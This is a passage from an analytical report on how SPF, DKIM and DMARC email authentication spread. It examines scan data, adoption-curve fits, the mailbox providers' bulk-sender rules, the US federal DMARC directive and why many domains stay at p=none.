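Measured adoption also depends on whether the count includes domains with no mail server. In Wang and colleagues' scan, restricting the Alexa list to domains that can receive mail raised DMARC adoption from 11.9% to 15.1% and DKIM adoption from 28.1% to 37.0%. This restriction makes sense for estimating how many organisations authenticate their mail, but less sense for measuring protection against forgery, because an attacker can forge mail from a domain that never sends any. Hu and Wang give the example of office.com, which had no mail server. A fraudster could still use its name to deceive Microsoft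 Office customers.

Raw counts of DMARC records are even harder to interpret. *DMARC policy growth 2020 through 2025* (2026), by the group that developed DMARC, uses DNS logs to track them and describes surges of up to millions of records a quarter, most of which often disappeared later. Some surges came from registrars, the companies that sell domain names, publishing a policy for every domain they held. Others came from a single wildcard record that covered tens of thousands of names belonging to equipment such as routers. One company's decision also had a large effect on the total. Ashiq and colleagues report that a DNS provider withdrew the DMARC records of 1.3 million domains in May 2022, and they counted about 5.9 million domains with DMARC the following January.

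### Why DKIM resists scanning

Scanning for DKIM means guessing selectors. Wang and colleagues improved their guesses by first collecting selectors that were already in use.

One of their two sources was passive DNS, which consists of logs of lookups that other computers had made. These include mail servers' requests for DKIM keys, and each request contains the selector. Two Chinese security companies, Qi-Anxin and 360, supplied logs from June 2015 to November 2020. The other source was 464 million DKIM signatures from mail that Coremail, a Chinese email company, had handled between March and October 2020. Together, the two sources contained 5.4 million domains with DKIM and 2.4 million different selectors, but covered only 101,934 of Alexa's top million domains.

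The team therefore ranked the selectors by how many domains used them. The most common was "mail", at 11.8% of the domains. In a trial on the top 10,000 sites, going beyond 40 selectors turned up few additional domains, so the team tried the 40 most common on the whole million. They found DKIM on 280,786 domains, or 28.1%, nearly three times as many as they had found from the logs and signatures.

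Choosing the right selectors matters more than trying many. In August 2019, Tatang's team tried 3,498 selectors, but 3,468 of them were dates, and the team found DKIM on about 11% of domains. Some of the difference between that and the higher figure from a year and a half later must be real growth, but probably not most of it.

DKIM adoption also varied widely by country. Wang and colleagues found it on 58.6% of .au (Australia) domains with mail servers, compared with 13.9% for .jp (Japan) and 7.8% for .cn (China). The Chinese figure was low even though the selectors came from Chinese data, which should have made DKIM easier to find on Chinese domains. A worldwide rule based on average coverage could therefore affect some countries much more than others.

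### How a few senders moved coverage

The fairest comparison between mail coverage and domain share uses figures for the same protocol in the same month. In April 2015, SPF covered 92% of Gmail's incoming mail, but only 47% of popular domains with mail servers used it, and 1.1% of those domains used DMARC. Durumeric and colleagues caution that Gmail's data is heavily skewed towards a few large webmail services, including Yahoo and Outlook, and internet providers' mail servers.

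Google's domain counts show that mail was concentrated in relatively few domains. In 2013, about 500,000 domains used DKIM and accounted for 76.9% of non-spam mail. By 2016, over two million domains used it, but their share of non-spam mail was only 9.9 percentage points higher. If the early adopters' share stayed the same, the average early adopter sent Gmail about 23 times as much mail as the average later adopter.

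Durumeric's team also measured encryption between mail servers, which shows how quickly a few companies can change coverage. Between 10 and 30 May 2014, the share of Gmail's outgoing mail that was encrypted in transit rose from 47% to 71%, which the team attributes to Yahoo and Outlook turning on encryption.

A large mail company can also sign mail for its customers. Wang and colleagues found that 289,120 domains shared one DKIM key belonging to Google's email service. Another 8,741 shared a key from Mailchimp, which sends newsletters. These customers may have had to change a setting, but they didn't have to run any signing software. If a newsletter company signs with its own domain instead, its clients' mail adds to DKIM coverage even if no client has a DKIM key.

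Domain share can also depend on a few companies, though different ones. In July 2018 SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl domain, began paying registrars for domains that used DMARC and mail encryption. SIDN's *Registrar Scorecard yields great results* reports that the number of domains with DMARC rose from 36,000 to 470,000 in six months, and the number with DKIM from 365,000 to 1,097,000. Registrars hold many domains that send little or no mail, so an increase like this may barely affect coverage.

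Personhood credentials have no equivalent of the email sender who accounts for millions of messages, because each person can vouch only for themselves. An issuer that already serves millions of people could still spread the credentials quickly, much as Google spread DKIM to its business customers. But each person would also have to use the credential, and one user is a tiny share of the legitimate accounts on most services.

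### Fitting a curve

A logistic curve describes adoption that starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off near a ceiling:

`s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))`

Here *s* is the share of domains with DMARC at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the growth rate, and *m* is the date when adoption reaches half of the ceiling. Rearranging the formula gives a straight line:

`ln[s / (K − s)] = r(t − m)`

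The fit below uses five scans of top-million lists, all from before the 2024 rules. The first four scans used Alexa's list and the last used Tranco's. The fit leaves out the 11.9% figure because its date is uncertain.

| Scan | Years since January 2015 | Observed share | ln[s / (1 − s)] | Fitted share, ceiling 100% | Fitted share, ceiling 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 0 | 0.97% | −4.63 | 1.3% | 1.1% |
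| October 2017 | 2.75 | 4.6% | −3.03 | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| December 2018 | 3.92 | 7.2% | −2.56 | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| May 2020 | 5.33 | 11.5% | −2.04 | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| May 2023 | 8.33 | 22.6% | −1.23 | 27.3% | 22.8% |

The first calculation assumes that every domain will eventually adopt DMARC, so *K* is 1. The times average 4.07 years and the values in the fourth column average −2.70. Multiplying each scan's difference from the average time by its difference from the average value, and adding up the products, gives 15.35. Dividing that by the sum of the squared time differences, 38.10, gives the least-squares slope, *r* = 0.403 a year. The line crosses zero at 4.07 + 2.70 / 0.403, or about 10.8 years after January 2015, so the curve reaches 50% in October 2025. It takes about 11 years to go from 10% to 90%.

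This curve is too low in the middle and almost five points too high in 2023, because growth was slowing. On the same logarithmic scale, the growth rate fell from 0.58 a year between the first two scans to 0.41, then 0.36, and finally 0.27 between 2020 and 2023.

A ceiling of 30% fits all five scans much better. The same calculation then gives *r* = 0.536 and puts the halfway point, 15%, in March 2021. On this curve, voluntary adoption was already levelling off before the 2024 rules, as we would expect if most domain owners had little to gain from DMARC.

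But five scans are very few for estimating three quantities, and the change of list may have affected the last scan. The omitted scan also weakens the case for a low ceiling. If it dates from February 2021, its 11.9% is below the 13% and 15% that the two curves give for that date, and growth sped up again afterwards. With that scan included, the curve with the 30% ceiling still fits better, but by a much smaller margin.

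### How far the 2024 rules distort the curve

Scans made after the Google and Yahoo rules took effect in February 2024 mix voluntary adoption with compliance. EasyDMARC, a vendor, attributes the surge in DMARC adoption between 2023 and 2025 to these rules. *DMARC growth in 2024*, from another vendor, Valimail, mentions a jump near the start of that year.

EasyDMARC's figures rose by 18.6 percentage points, from 29.1% to 47.7%. The part that the rules explain depends on what would have happened without them. Assume that the two scans were two years apart:

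| Growth without the rules | Expected share in 2025 | Points left for the rules to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Curve with a 100% ceiling | 47.9% | none |
| Growth at the 2020–2023 rate, no lower ceiling | 41.3% | about 6 |
| Curve with a 30% ceiling | 29.7% | 18 |

The first estimate is hard to believe because it assumes a growth rate that DMARC had not kept up since 2020. The last assumes a ceiling that a handful of scans can't establish, and the list was already close to that ceiling in 2023. About six points is a reasonable middle estimate, but the data fit anything from a small effect to one that explains almost the whole rise.

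The curve with a 100% ceiling gives 52.4% for January 2026, close to EasyDMARC's 52.1% for early that year. The match is probably a coincidence, because the curve was already too high in 2023 and EasyDMARC's list showed more adoption that year than the top-million list did. On the logarithmic scale, EasyDMARC's series grew by 0.40 a year from 2023 to 2025, but by only about 0.18 over the following year. This growth was slower than in any interval before the rules, as one might expect if most of the senders affected by the rules had complied by then.

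## What changed when mailbox providers and governments required authentication?

Between 2022 and 2025 the largest mailbox providers began to refuse bulk mail that lacked authentication. More senders then set it up, and Google reported far fewer unauthenticated messages, although some of that improvement would have happened anyway. In 2017 the US government had set a stricter requirement for a smaller group, directing federal agencies to publish `p=reject`. A year later, at least half of their domains had done so.

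### The provider rules

Gmail first required all senders to use either SPF or DKIM, starting in November 2022, according to Trend Micro, a security company. Kumaran (2023), writing for Google in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reported that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received had since fallen by 75%.

The same post, dated 3 October 2023, announced stricter rules for bulk senders, defined as those sending more than 5,000 messages to Gmail addresses in one day. From February 2024, they would have to authenticate their mail properly, let recipients unsubscribe with one click, and keep spam complaints below a set rate. Yahoo publicly backed the change and started enforcing its own version in the same month.

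According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail counts mail from a domain and its subdomains together, so a company that sends 2,500 messages from its main domain and 2,500 from a subdomain has reached the limit. A domain that reaches the limit once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. The rule covers mail to personal Gmail accounts but not to the business accounts that Google hosts. According to Yahoo's *FAQs*, Yahoo sets no public threshold and includes forged messages when it measures a domain's volume. A small firm could therefore count as a bulk sender because a spammer is using its name.

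Microsoft followed on 2 April 2025, announcing a similar rule for Outlook.com, Hotmail and Live addresses in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025). Under the first version, preserved in ElevenForum's *Outlook.com New Requirements for High‐Volume Senders*, failing messages would go to the junk folder from 5 May and be refused only at some later date. On 29 April Microsoft changed the penalty to refusal, partly because, it said, senders and recipients would otherwise be confused about why a message was in the junk folder (quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*). The refusals began on 5 May (BetaNews, *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules*, 2025), so senders had six days' notice of the harsher penalty.

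| Rule | Senders covered | SPF and DKIM | Minimum DMARC policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, November 2022 | Everyone | Either | None required |
| Gmail, February 2024 | About 5,000 messages or more in a day | Both | `p=none` |
| Yahoo, February 2024 | "Significant volume", with no number given | Both | `p=none` |
| Microsoft, May 2025 | 5,000 messages or more in a day | Both | `p=none` |

In November 2025 Google warned that Gmail was "ramping up" enforcement, including permanent refusals, but it did not change the requirements. *Google warns* (2025), a post on the email delivery blog Spam Resource, infers that enforcement had been piecemeal and selective until then.

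### How the penalties escalate

Gmail first penalized bulk senders by delaying some of their mail. Under Google's guidance from the spring of 2024, a small portion of the messages that failed its requirements would get temporary errors. A mail server normally tries again after a temporary error, so the message arrives late, and the sender can use the error code to find out what to fix. From April 2024, Gmail would gradually start rejecting messages. For example, the sender of a newsletter without a valid DKIM signature might first receive code 4.7.30, for slowed delivery, and later 5.7.30, for a blocked message.

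Senders face much lighter penalties for a missing DMARC record. Google postponed enforcing the DMARC requirement until at least June 2024, and its current table of penalties lists only the loss of help with delivery problems. Its error codes include a temporary one for a missing record (4.7.31) but no permanent one. Microsoft's stated rules are stricter. Its *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* lists a DMARC record among the requirements that a high-volume sender must meet to avoid refusal, but its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still describes the original plan of using the junk folder first.

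The alignment requirement probably does more against forgery than the requirement to publish a DMARC record. Both Google and Microsoft require the domain in a bulk message's visible From address to align with a domain that SPF or DKIM has verified. Gmail may delay, refuse or send to spam any bulk message that fails this test, even if the domain's owner has published only `p=none`, the DMARC policy that requests no action against failing mail. Gmail exempts forwarded messages and mailing lists because legitimate messages sent these ways often fail the test.

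*The Rise of DMARC Adoption* (2024), by the vendor dmarcian, reports that the vast majority of domains that adopted DMARC during the surge stayed at the minimum, `p=none`. dmarcian expects them to stay there until Google or Yahoo requires more.

### What Google reported

Google published results in October 2024, about eight months after the bulk rule took effect. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* lists three:

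- a 65% reduction in unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users
- 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024
- 50% more bulk senders following best security practices

The last figure has no baseline. If the number of bulk senders stayed the same, at most two-thirds of them followed these practices before, because a 50% increase from a higher share would exceed 100%. The share of mail covered could still have been very high, since the largest senders account for so much of the mail.

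*Time to Get Strict With DMARC* (Dark Reading, 2024) describes the 265 billion as a total for the year so far, which is a little under 1 billion messages a day over about nine months. Kumaran had said that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, so the daily reduction equals about 6% of what the filters were already stopping.

The two numbers also count different things. An unauthenticated message may be legitimate. If a newsletter company adds DKIM to 10 million newsletters, the count of unauthenticated messages falls by 10 million, but people receive the same mail. We therefore can't read the 265 billion as spam that disappeared.

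If the 65% and the 265 billion describe the same reduction, Gmail would otherwise have received about 408 billion unauthenticated messages in that period, or 1.5 billion a day. That is only a tenth of the unwanted mail that Gmail blocks. Google doesn't specify in its short summary whether its count includes messages that its filters stopped. If it does, at least nine-tenths of the blocked mail must already have carried some form of authentication. If the count includes only messages that got past the filters, we can't learn anything about attackers from the comparison.

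The 65% and the earlier 75% may not share a starting point, because Kumaran's 75% was for messages that users received and the 65% is for messages sent to them. If the two can be combined, unauthenticated mail fell to about 9% of its level before November 2022.

### How much the rules caused

Unauthenticated mail was already declining before Gmail required authentication. Google's figures show that it fell from 8.6% of non-spam mail in December 2013 to 2.6% in February 2016, a 70% reduction in a little over two years, or about 42% a year. If that pace had continued, roughly two-thirds of the 65% reduction would have happened without the 2024 rule.

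This comparison almost certainly overstates what the old trend would have achieved without the rules. The senders still unauthenticated in 2023 had ignored authentication for a decade, and the early gains came from a few very large companies that could only switch once. I would credit the rules with most of the reduction, though some of it may be a delayed effect of the 2022 rule. Also, a share of legitimate mail isn't the same measure as a number of messages.

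DMARC records provide a second test of the rule's effect. Dark Reading, citing Valimail's data, reported that about 55,000 domains a month added a record in 2023 and 110,000 a month in the third quarter of 2024. Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* tracked 72.85 million domains and found 2.32 million new adopters between 1 February and 18 December 2024, more than double the rate of the same period in 2023. If adoption would otherwise have continued at the 2023 rate, the rule accounts for more than half of the new adopters, or about 1.6% of all the domains tracked.

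Both baselines include the last months of 2023, when some senders were already responding to the October announcement, so these comparisons may understate the effect. But only about six of 18.6 percentage points were attributable to the rules in the previous section's comparison with EasyDMARC's data. The rules plausibly account for between one-third and somewhat more than half of new adoption.

The timing is better evidence that the deadline itself mattered. Valimail saw 2.5 million domains add authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024, over half a million of them among the top 10 million domains. At the 2023 pace, two months would have brought about 110,000 new DMARC records. Valimail's counts may not cover the same domains, and a registrar can publish records for many unused domains at once. Still, an increase this large is unlikely to have coincided with the February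 deadline by chance.

The surge also faded quickly. Dark Reading calculates that even if 110,000 domains adopted DMARC each month, the top 25 million would need nearly 15 more years to finish. Most of these domains probably send too little mail for the bulk-sender rules to affect them.

Companies that had lagged made the largest gains. Red Sift checked samples of large public companies against the new requirements in January and December 2024. The share that would fail dropped from 50% to 31% among 72 Japanese companies, but only from 6.5% to 4.3% among 92 American ones, a difference of two companies.

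### The US federal directive

On 16 October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01, which gave civilian federal agencies 90 days to publish at least `p=none` for their domains and a year to reach `p=reject` (CISA, *BOD 18-01*). Agencies had to submit a plan within 30 days and then report progress every month, while DHS scanned their domains to check.

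*The Coverage Gap* (Mellafe, 2026), a study of Chilean cybersecurity, says that DMARC adoption at the agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months, and later to over 99%. It calls these the most-cited results for a mandate of this kind, but gives no separate source for the percentages.

The 14% probably measures enforcement of DMARC rather than adoption. The Internet Society (2017), a non-profit organisation, reported that under 40% of top federal agencies had started to adopt DMARC and 14% were enforcing it. If the number comes from this report, the popular comparison exaggerates the increase, because it compares enforcement at the start with what may be only publication at the end.

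Three security companies, Agari, Valimail and Proofpoint, tracked the agencies at the time. Agari's counts appear in eWeek's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies* (2018) and in Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption*. Valimail published its own counts in *Half of Federal Agencies On Track With DHS Email Requirement as Deadline* (2018), and MediaPost adds some details.

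| Date | Company that counted | Domains with a DMARC record | Domains with `p=reject` |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Valimail | 18.5% | 4%, possibly including `p=quarantine` |
| November 2017 | Agari | 34% | – |
| January 2018 | Proofpoint | at least 52% | about 15% |
| July 2018 | Agari | 81% | 52% |
| 9 October 2018 | Valimail (1,315 domains) | 75% | 50% |
| 15 October 2018 | Agari (1,144 domains) | 85% | 74% |
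| Later in 2018 | Proofpoint | 74% | 62% |

The companies used different lists of domains, so only rows from the same company are comparable. All three recorded a large increase in publication. In Agari's counts, it rose from 34% to 85% in eleven months. All three also found that many agencies missed the deadline, as SecurityWeek (2018) noted.

The best official check comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) analysed DHS scans from May 2019, nineteen months after the directive. Across all the domains, compliance with each email and web requirement was between about 83% and 99%. The popular claim's final figure of 91% for DMARC is within that range and therefore plausible, though its starting figure is doubtful.

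GAO also found that only 7% of 83 agencies met every requirement on every domain. This figure is a poor measure of DMARC adoption because the directive also covered web encryption and outdated ciphers, and more than 50 agencies relied on email suppliers that didn't let them turn off one of those ciphers. However, DHS officials told GAO that many agencies struggled with a DMARC requirement because it was complex.

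Much of the early progress was on domains that were not set up to send mail, where an owner can publish `p=reject` without risk of losing messages. MediaPost's *Most Executive Branch Domains Now Employ DMARC* reports Agari's finding that 66% of the federal domains at `p=reject` in July 2018 were of this kind. So three months before the deadline, only about 18% of all the domains Agari counted were both sending mail and at `p=reject`. On the eve of the deadline, 278 domains either had no policy or were still at `p=none`, and 250 of them were active.

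Federal agencies' large lead over big companies in DMARC adoption is hard to explain by anything except the directive. In July 2018, nine months after the directive, 81% of federal domains had a DMARC policy and 52% had reached `p=reject`, compared with about a third and 5% of the Fortune 500, according to Agari. Agencies may have made some progress without the directive, since the Internet Society found that the number of top federal sites with valid DMARC records nearly doubled between May and late October 2017, and most of that period came before it.

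Softer government policies have also worked, if Mellafe's figures are right. The Netherlands tells central government bodies to adopt DMARC or explain publicly why they haven't, and he reports that more than 95% of their domains have it. Chile only advises its government bodies to adopt it, and he puts adoption there at around 12%. He warns that the countries' figures are not strictly comparable and that some come from the governments themselves.

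### Why the providers could require it

A federal agency has to follow a DHS directive, but Google has no authority over the businesses that send mail to Gmail. It can only refuse their messages, which also inconveniences its own users.

That threat works because a few companies receive much of the world's mail. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* says Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users. A retailer that stops reaching Gmail loses a large part of its mailing list. Senders could ignore the same demand from a small provider. A sender that adds DKIM satisfies every receiver, so one large provider's rule also improves authentication for the others.

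Google and Yahoo also acted together, which reduced the risk that either would lose customers to the other. They introduced similar requirements in the same month, so senders could follow one set of instructions. This resembles the coordinated changes that Thaler recommends, except that the two companies needed no outside organisation to arrange it. Microsoft joined fifteen months later, after most large senders had already made the changes for Google and Yahoo.

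Authentication was already common by then, so the bulk rule put relatively little legitimate mail at risk. Google had measured 97.4% coverage in 2016, and unauthenticated mail fell further after November 2022. Kumaran wrote that many senders already met most of the requirements. The providers' mandate therefore completed a long period of voluntary adoption by the largest senders, and it doesn't show that a receiver could have imposed the same rule when coverage was 20%.

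The federal directive was able to start from low coverage because it didn't ask anyone to refuse mail from agencies without a DMARC record. An agency that missed the deadline had to answer to DHS, but its messages still arrived. Similarly, a government could order its own offices to issue or accept personhood credentials while almost nobody has one, but a website that turns away everyone without one needs most of its honest users to have one first.

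Because the rule applied only to bulk senders, Google had fewer organisations to persuade. These senders tend to have technical staff or a paid supplier, and their business depends on their email being delivered. Microsoft said in its announcement that it was starting with large senders for a similar reason, because they have a broader effect on the safety of inboxes.

Many bulk senders also use the same few companies to send their newsletters and receipts. Ash Morin of dmarcian argues that the new rules gave these companies a greater stake in building correct SPF, DKIM and DMARC settings into customer sign-up. One company can update its software and send instructions to thousands of clients, but it usually can't finish the job alone because each client controls the DNS records for its own domain. According to Transports Québec's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024*,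 users of one newsletter platform had to send from their own domain, set up DMARC, add another DNS record, and contact the platform's staff to activate DKIM.

### The cost to small senders

One objection to these rules is that large providers designed them and the burden falls on small operators. A multinational can assign an engineer to find every server that sends mail in its name, while a club or family business may have to learn what DNS is. dmarcian, which sells DMARC services, says email authentication has gone from a subject for specialists to one for marketing departments and small business owners.

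On paper, small senders are exempt from most of the rules. Mailgun, a vendor, found in a survey that 36.9% of senders weren't familiar with the Google and Yahoo requirements, but it notes that many low-volume senders had little to change. Publishing `p=none` is also easy, and Agari's founder told eWeek that it could take five minutes. But Gmail's 2022 rule requires SPF or DKIM from everyone, and it isn't always clear whom the bulk rules cover. Office Watch, a site for users of Microsoft software, points out that Microsoft didn't explain whether its threshold of 5,000 messages a day was an average, and advises anyone with a custom domain, including families, to comply.

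Some people now lose mail through no fault of their own. In a comment under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, a user describes buying event tickets with a personal-domain address that was over 20 years old and now forwards to Outlook.com. The verification message never arrived, and the user believes Outlook.com refused it. This is plausible because forwarding normally breaks SPF, but the comment includes no error code to confirm it. Recipients can't easily protect themselves because, according to the first version of Microsoft's announcement, adding a sender to a personal safe list would not override the rule.

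Senders can also suffer from a receiver's mistakes. Another commenter on the Microsoft page collected DKIM results for more than 20,000 domains and blamed Microsoft's systems for temporary failures in checking valid signatures. A business wrote there that Outlook.com was refusing its messages even though they passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Someone replied that its visible domain probably didn't align, but a DMARC pass requires alignment, so misalignment can't be the whole explanation if the business read its results correctly.

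These individual complaints can't show how common the problem is. Some of the faults behind them can be fixed quickly. When Outlook.com refused one company's mail in May 2026 because of a DKIM fault, an adviser on Microsoft Learn (2026) said that Microsoft typically accepts such mail within 24 hours of a correction. A sender with no technical help may take much longer to find the fault.

To settle the objection, we would need to know how many legitimate messages the providers have refused and how many of those came from small senders. We can't learn this from Google's published results, because they don't separate the unauthenticated messages that stopped arriving into forgeries, newsletters that now carry a signature, and legitimate messages that were refused, such as a club's invitation.

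## Why do so many domains stop before asking for forged mail to be refused?

The provider rules accept `p=none`, and more than half of the domains with a DMARC record use nothing stronger. EasyDMARC counted 523,921 domains with a record in 2023, of which 233,249 (44.5%) enforced DMARC by asking for quarantine or rejection. In early 2026 it counted 937,931, of which 411,935 (43.9%) enforced it. The number of domains with a record had grown by 79%, and the number enforcing DMARC by 77%.

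Publishers were no more likely to enforce DMARC after the rules than before, but about 179,000 more domains came to enforce it. Enforcing domains rose from 13% to 23% of all the domains EasyDMARC checked. If every new publisher had stopped at `p=none` and no older one had moved to enforcement, the share of publishers enforcing would have dropped to 25%.

The share of domains with DMARC records that enforce had probably been rising. Länge and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Tatang's team in which almost 75% of DMARC records used `p=none`, so only about a quarter enforced. They add that the situation has not improved since, citing Kondo's 2025 measurement that under 20% of domains enforce. But that figure counts all domains, including those without DMARC records. Among domains that publish one, the share is a little under 40%.

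Many of the newer publishers also don't monitor what happens to mail sent in their name. To get reports from receivers, an owner puts an address in the record's `rua` tag. In EasyDMARC's data, the share of publishers with such an address fell from 66% in 2023 to 59% in 2026. Only 17% combined `p=reject` with reports.

Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, found much the same in DNS data for the million most popular domains. On 18 July 2026, 458,467 of them had a DMARC record, and 46.9% of those enforced it. The most common record, used by 58,064 domains, was just `v=DMARC1; p=none;`. Another 32,682 domains had the same text without the last semicolon, bringing these bare records to about a fifth of all DMARC records in the data. They protect nobody and collect no reports, and Berezin thinks they are starter policies that owners pasted in to satisfy a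 checklist.

The enforcing share had also fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. A month is too short to establish a trend, since one hosting company could cause a drop of that size by changing its customers' records.

Two vendors' counts show how much the answer depends on the sample. *Email Authentication 2026* (DMARCguard, 2026) covers 5.5 million domains, and *State of DMARC 2026* (Chenard, 2026) covers the top 100,000.

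| Date | Domains checked | With a DMARC record | Share of those that enforce | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.8 million | 29.1% | 44.5% | EasyDMARC |
| April 2025 | 100,000 | 55.6% | 47.0% | Länge and colleagues |
| Early 2026 | 1.8 million | 52.1% | 43.9% | EasyDMARC |
| February 2026 | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 42.0% | DMARCguard |
| July 2026 | 1 million | about 46% | 46.9% | Berezin |
| August 2026 | 99,310 | 58.1% | 64.0% | Chenard |

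Chenard's 64.0% is the outlier. Compared with the April 2025 figure for a list of the same size, it would mean that enforcing domains rose from 26% to 37% of the list in sixteen months, while publication hardly changed. Differences in the lists and in the definition of enforcement seem more likely to explain much of the gap. For example, Länge and colleagues don't count a domain that leaves its subdomains at `none`.

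Berezin also found that Google's business email service receives mail for 21.8% of the domains that have mail servers and Microsoft's for 16.8%, or 38.6% together. The share of such domains running their own server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. Berezin worries mainly about outages, but this concentration also means that two companies decide how to treat `p=reject` requests at more than a third of popular domains. They could also press their customers to enforce DMARC, though they usually don't control a customer's DNS records or the other services that send mail in its name.

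### A hundred thousand domains, scanned daily

Finding out whether domains pass through `p=none` or stay there requires repeated measurements. Länge and colleagues took the top 100,000 domains from a February 2025 Tranco list and looked up their DMARC records every day from April to December 2025. They sorted the valid records into eight classes, based on four levels of protection for the recipient and whether the owner asks for reports. The table gives each class's share of the 54,961 valid records on 1 April 2025.

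| Level | What the owner asks receivers to do with failing mail | No reports (A) | Reports (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, for the main domain or its subdomains | 15.5% | 35.7% |
| 2 | Quarantine, but only for a percentage of messages | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 3 | At least quarantine, for every message | 3.3% | 17.0% |
| 4 | Reject every message | 2.9% | 23.8% |

Level 2 exists because the 2015 version of DMARC had a `pct` tag that let a domain owner apply the policy to only some of the failing messages, such as half. An attacker can get around that by sending more messages.

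The researchers recommend that owners start at 1B, fix whatever the reports reveal and finish at 4B. Over the eight months, the share of the 100,000 domains with any DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%. The share at 4B rose from 13.1% to 14.8%, and the share with other valid configurations rose from 41.9% to 43.0%. Throughout the period, about 0.6% of domains had an invalid record. Some of their owners had left out the "mailto:" before their reporting address or separated the tags with commas, and a few had misspelt the policy, as in "quarantinei".

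The largest movements between the first scan and the last were these:

| April 2025 | December 2025 | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| 1B (no action, reports) | 3B (at least quarantine, reports) | 1,257 |
| No record | 1A (no action, no reports) | 1,132 |
| No record | 1B | 1,126 |
| 1B | 4B (reject, reports) | 968 |
| No record | 3B | 543 |
| 3B | 4B | 447 |
| 1A | 1B | 407 |
| No record | 4B | 398 |

So some owners do treat `p=none` as a first step. In the daily scans, 37% of the 4,069 domains that began without a record and later published a valid one started at level 3 or 4. That helps explain why the enforcing share in EasyDMARC's data stayed flat when so many new domains published records.

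Over the whole eight months, 89.3% of the domains kept the same configuration or remained without one. Another 7.5% changed once and 2.4% twice. 1A, which tied for the most common entry point, offers neither protection nor information. Länge and colleagues note that its only advantage is that it may satisfy a mailbox provider's requirement.

A few owners went back to having no record. The scans found 185 domains that went from no record to 3B and back, and 159 that did the same with 4B. The researchers suspect the first group lost too much genuine mail. Some of these reversals may only be DNS faults, because the researchers counted a domain they couldn't reach as having no record.

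### When would half of them get there?

A rise of 1.7 percentage points in eight months is about 2.6 points a year. Starting from 14.8% in December 2025, the recommended configuration would reach half of the list after

`(50 − 14.8) / 2.55 ≈ 13.8 years`

or in about 2039.

A straight line does not account for where the new adopters come from. Another method is to sort the domains into three groups and assume that the fraction of each group that moves stays the same in every eight-month period. Most of these fractions come from the large flows above. The smaller flows are estimates from the daily scans, and the departures are set so that the totals match December's. For example, about 1,970 domains joined 4B while the group grew by about 1,710, so roughly 260 must have left.

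| Group at the start of eight months | Ends with no valid record | Ends with another valid record | Ends at 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valid record | 92.1% | 7.0% | 0.9% |
| Another valid record | 1.4% | 94.8% | 3.8% |
| 4B | 0.6% | 1.4% | 98.0% |

Applying this table repeatedly puts half of the domains at 4B after about 21 years, in 2047. Growth slows because fewer domains remain without a record and more domains leave 4B as the group grows. 4B eventually levels off at about 60%.

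The date depends heavily on the departure rate, which is the least certain number. Halving the rate brings the date forward to about 2041. Doubling it stops 4B at around 43%, so it never reaches half.

Both projections assume that domain owners will keep behaving as they did in 2025. Judging by the rush before the February 2024 deadline, a Google or Microsoft rule requiring quarantine or rejection would make both projections too low within months. They may also be too optimistic. Microsoft's rule for bulk senders took effect in the second month of the scans, so some of the growth may be compliance with that rule, although Länge and colleagues saw no sudden jumps. The transition table also treats all domains in a group as equally likely to move. If most of the 89% that never changed belong to owners who never will change them, the willing owners will run out and growth will stall early. But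 if Chenard's count is right, enforcement is already spreading much faster than either method projects.

Level 4B is a strict target, since a domain at 4A protects recipients just as well and one at level 3 protects them nearly as well. About 26% of the list was already at level 3 or 4 in April 2025, so half of it will enforce DMARC in the ordinary sense well before half of it reaches 4B. Less popular domains will take longer.

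### Why owners hold back

Before moving to `p=reject`, a domain's owner needs to know that all of its genuine mail passes DMARC checks. The IETF's revised DMARC standard requires owners to fix any legitimate mail that fails before they enforce, and warns that this can take many months of reading reports. It takes longer when some services send mail only rarely. A school that uses an outside ticketing company for one fundraiser a year won't see that company in its reports until the fundraiser takes place.

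EasyDMARC blames this kind of complexity for slow progress among the Inc. 5000, a list of fast-growing American companies that often use many online services to send mail. In early 2026, 4,066 of them had a DMARC record, but more than half were still at `p=none`. More than 80% of the Fortune 500 enforced DMARC. The largest companies probably use more such services than the Inc. 5000 do, so the difference must lie in their staff, budgets or how much they lose when someone impersonates them.

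A company can at least ask a supplier to sign with the company's domain, but it has no such influence over forwarders, because recipients choose them. Many forwarders alter messages, which breaks the DKIM signatures. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, call it "operationally infeasible" for senders to cover every possible forwarder.

For some domains, stopping before `p=reject` is correct under the standard. The IETF advises any domain whose users might post to mailing lists not to publish `p=reject`. It advises owners who want to do so anyway to first spend at least a month at `p=none`, then as long at `p=quarantine`, and compare the results. A university that stays at `p=quarantine` is therefore following official advice, and counting every domain below `p=reject` as a failure overstates the problem.

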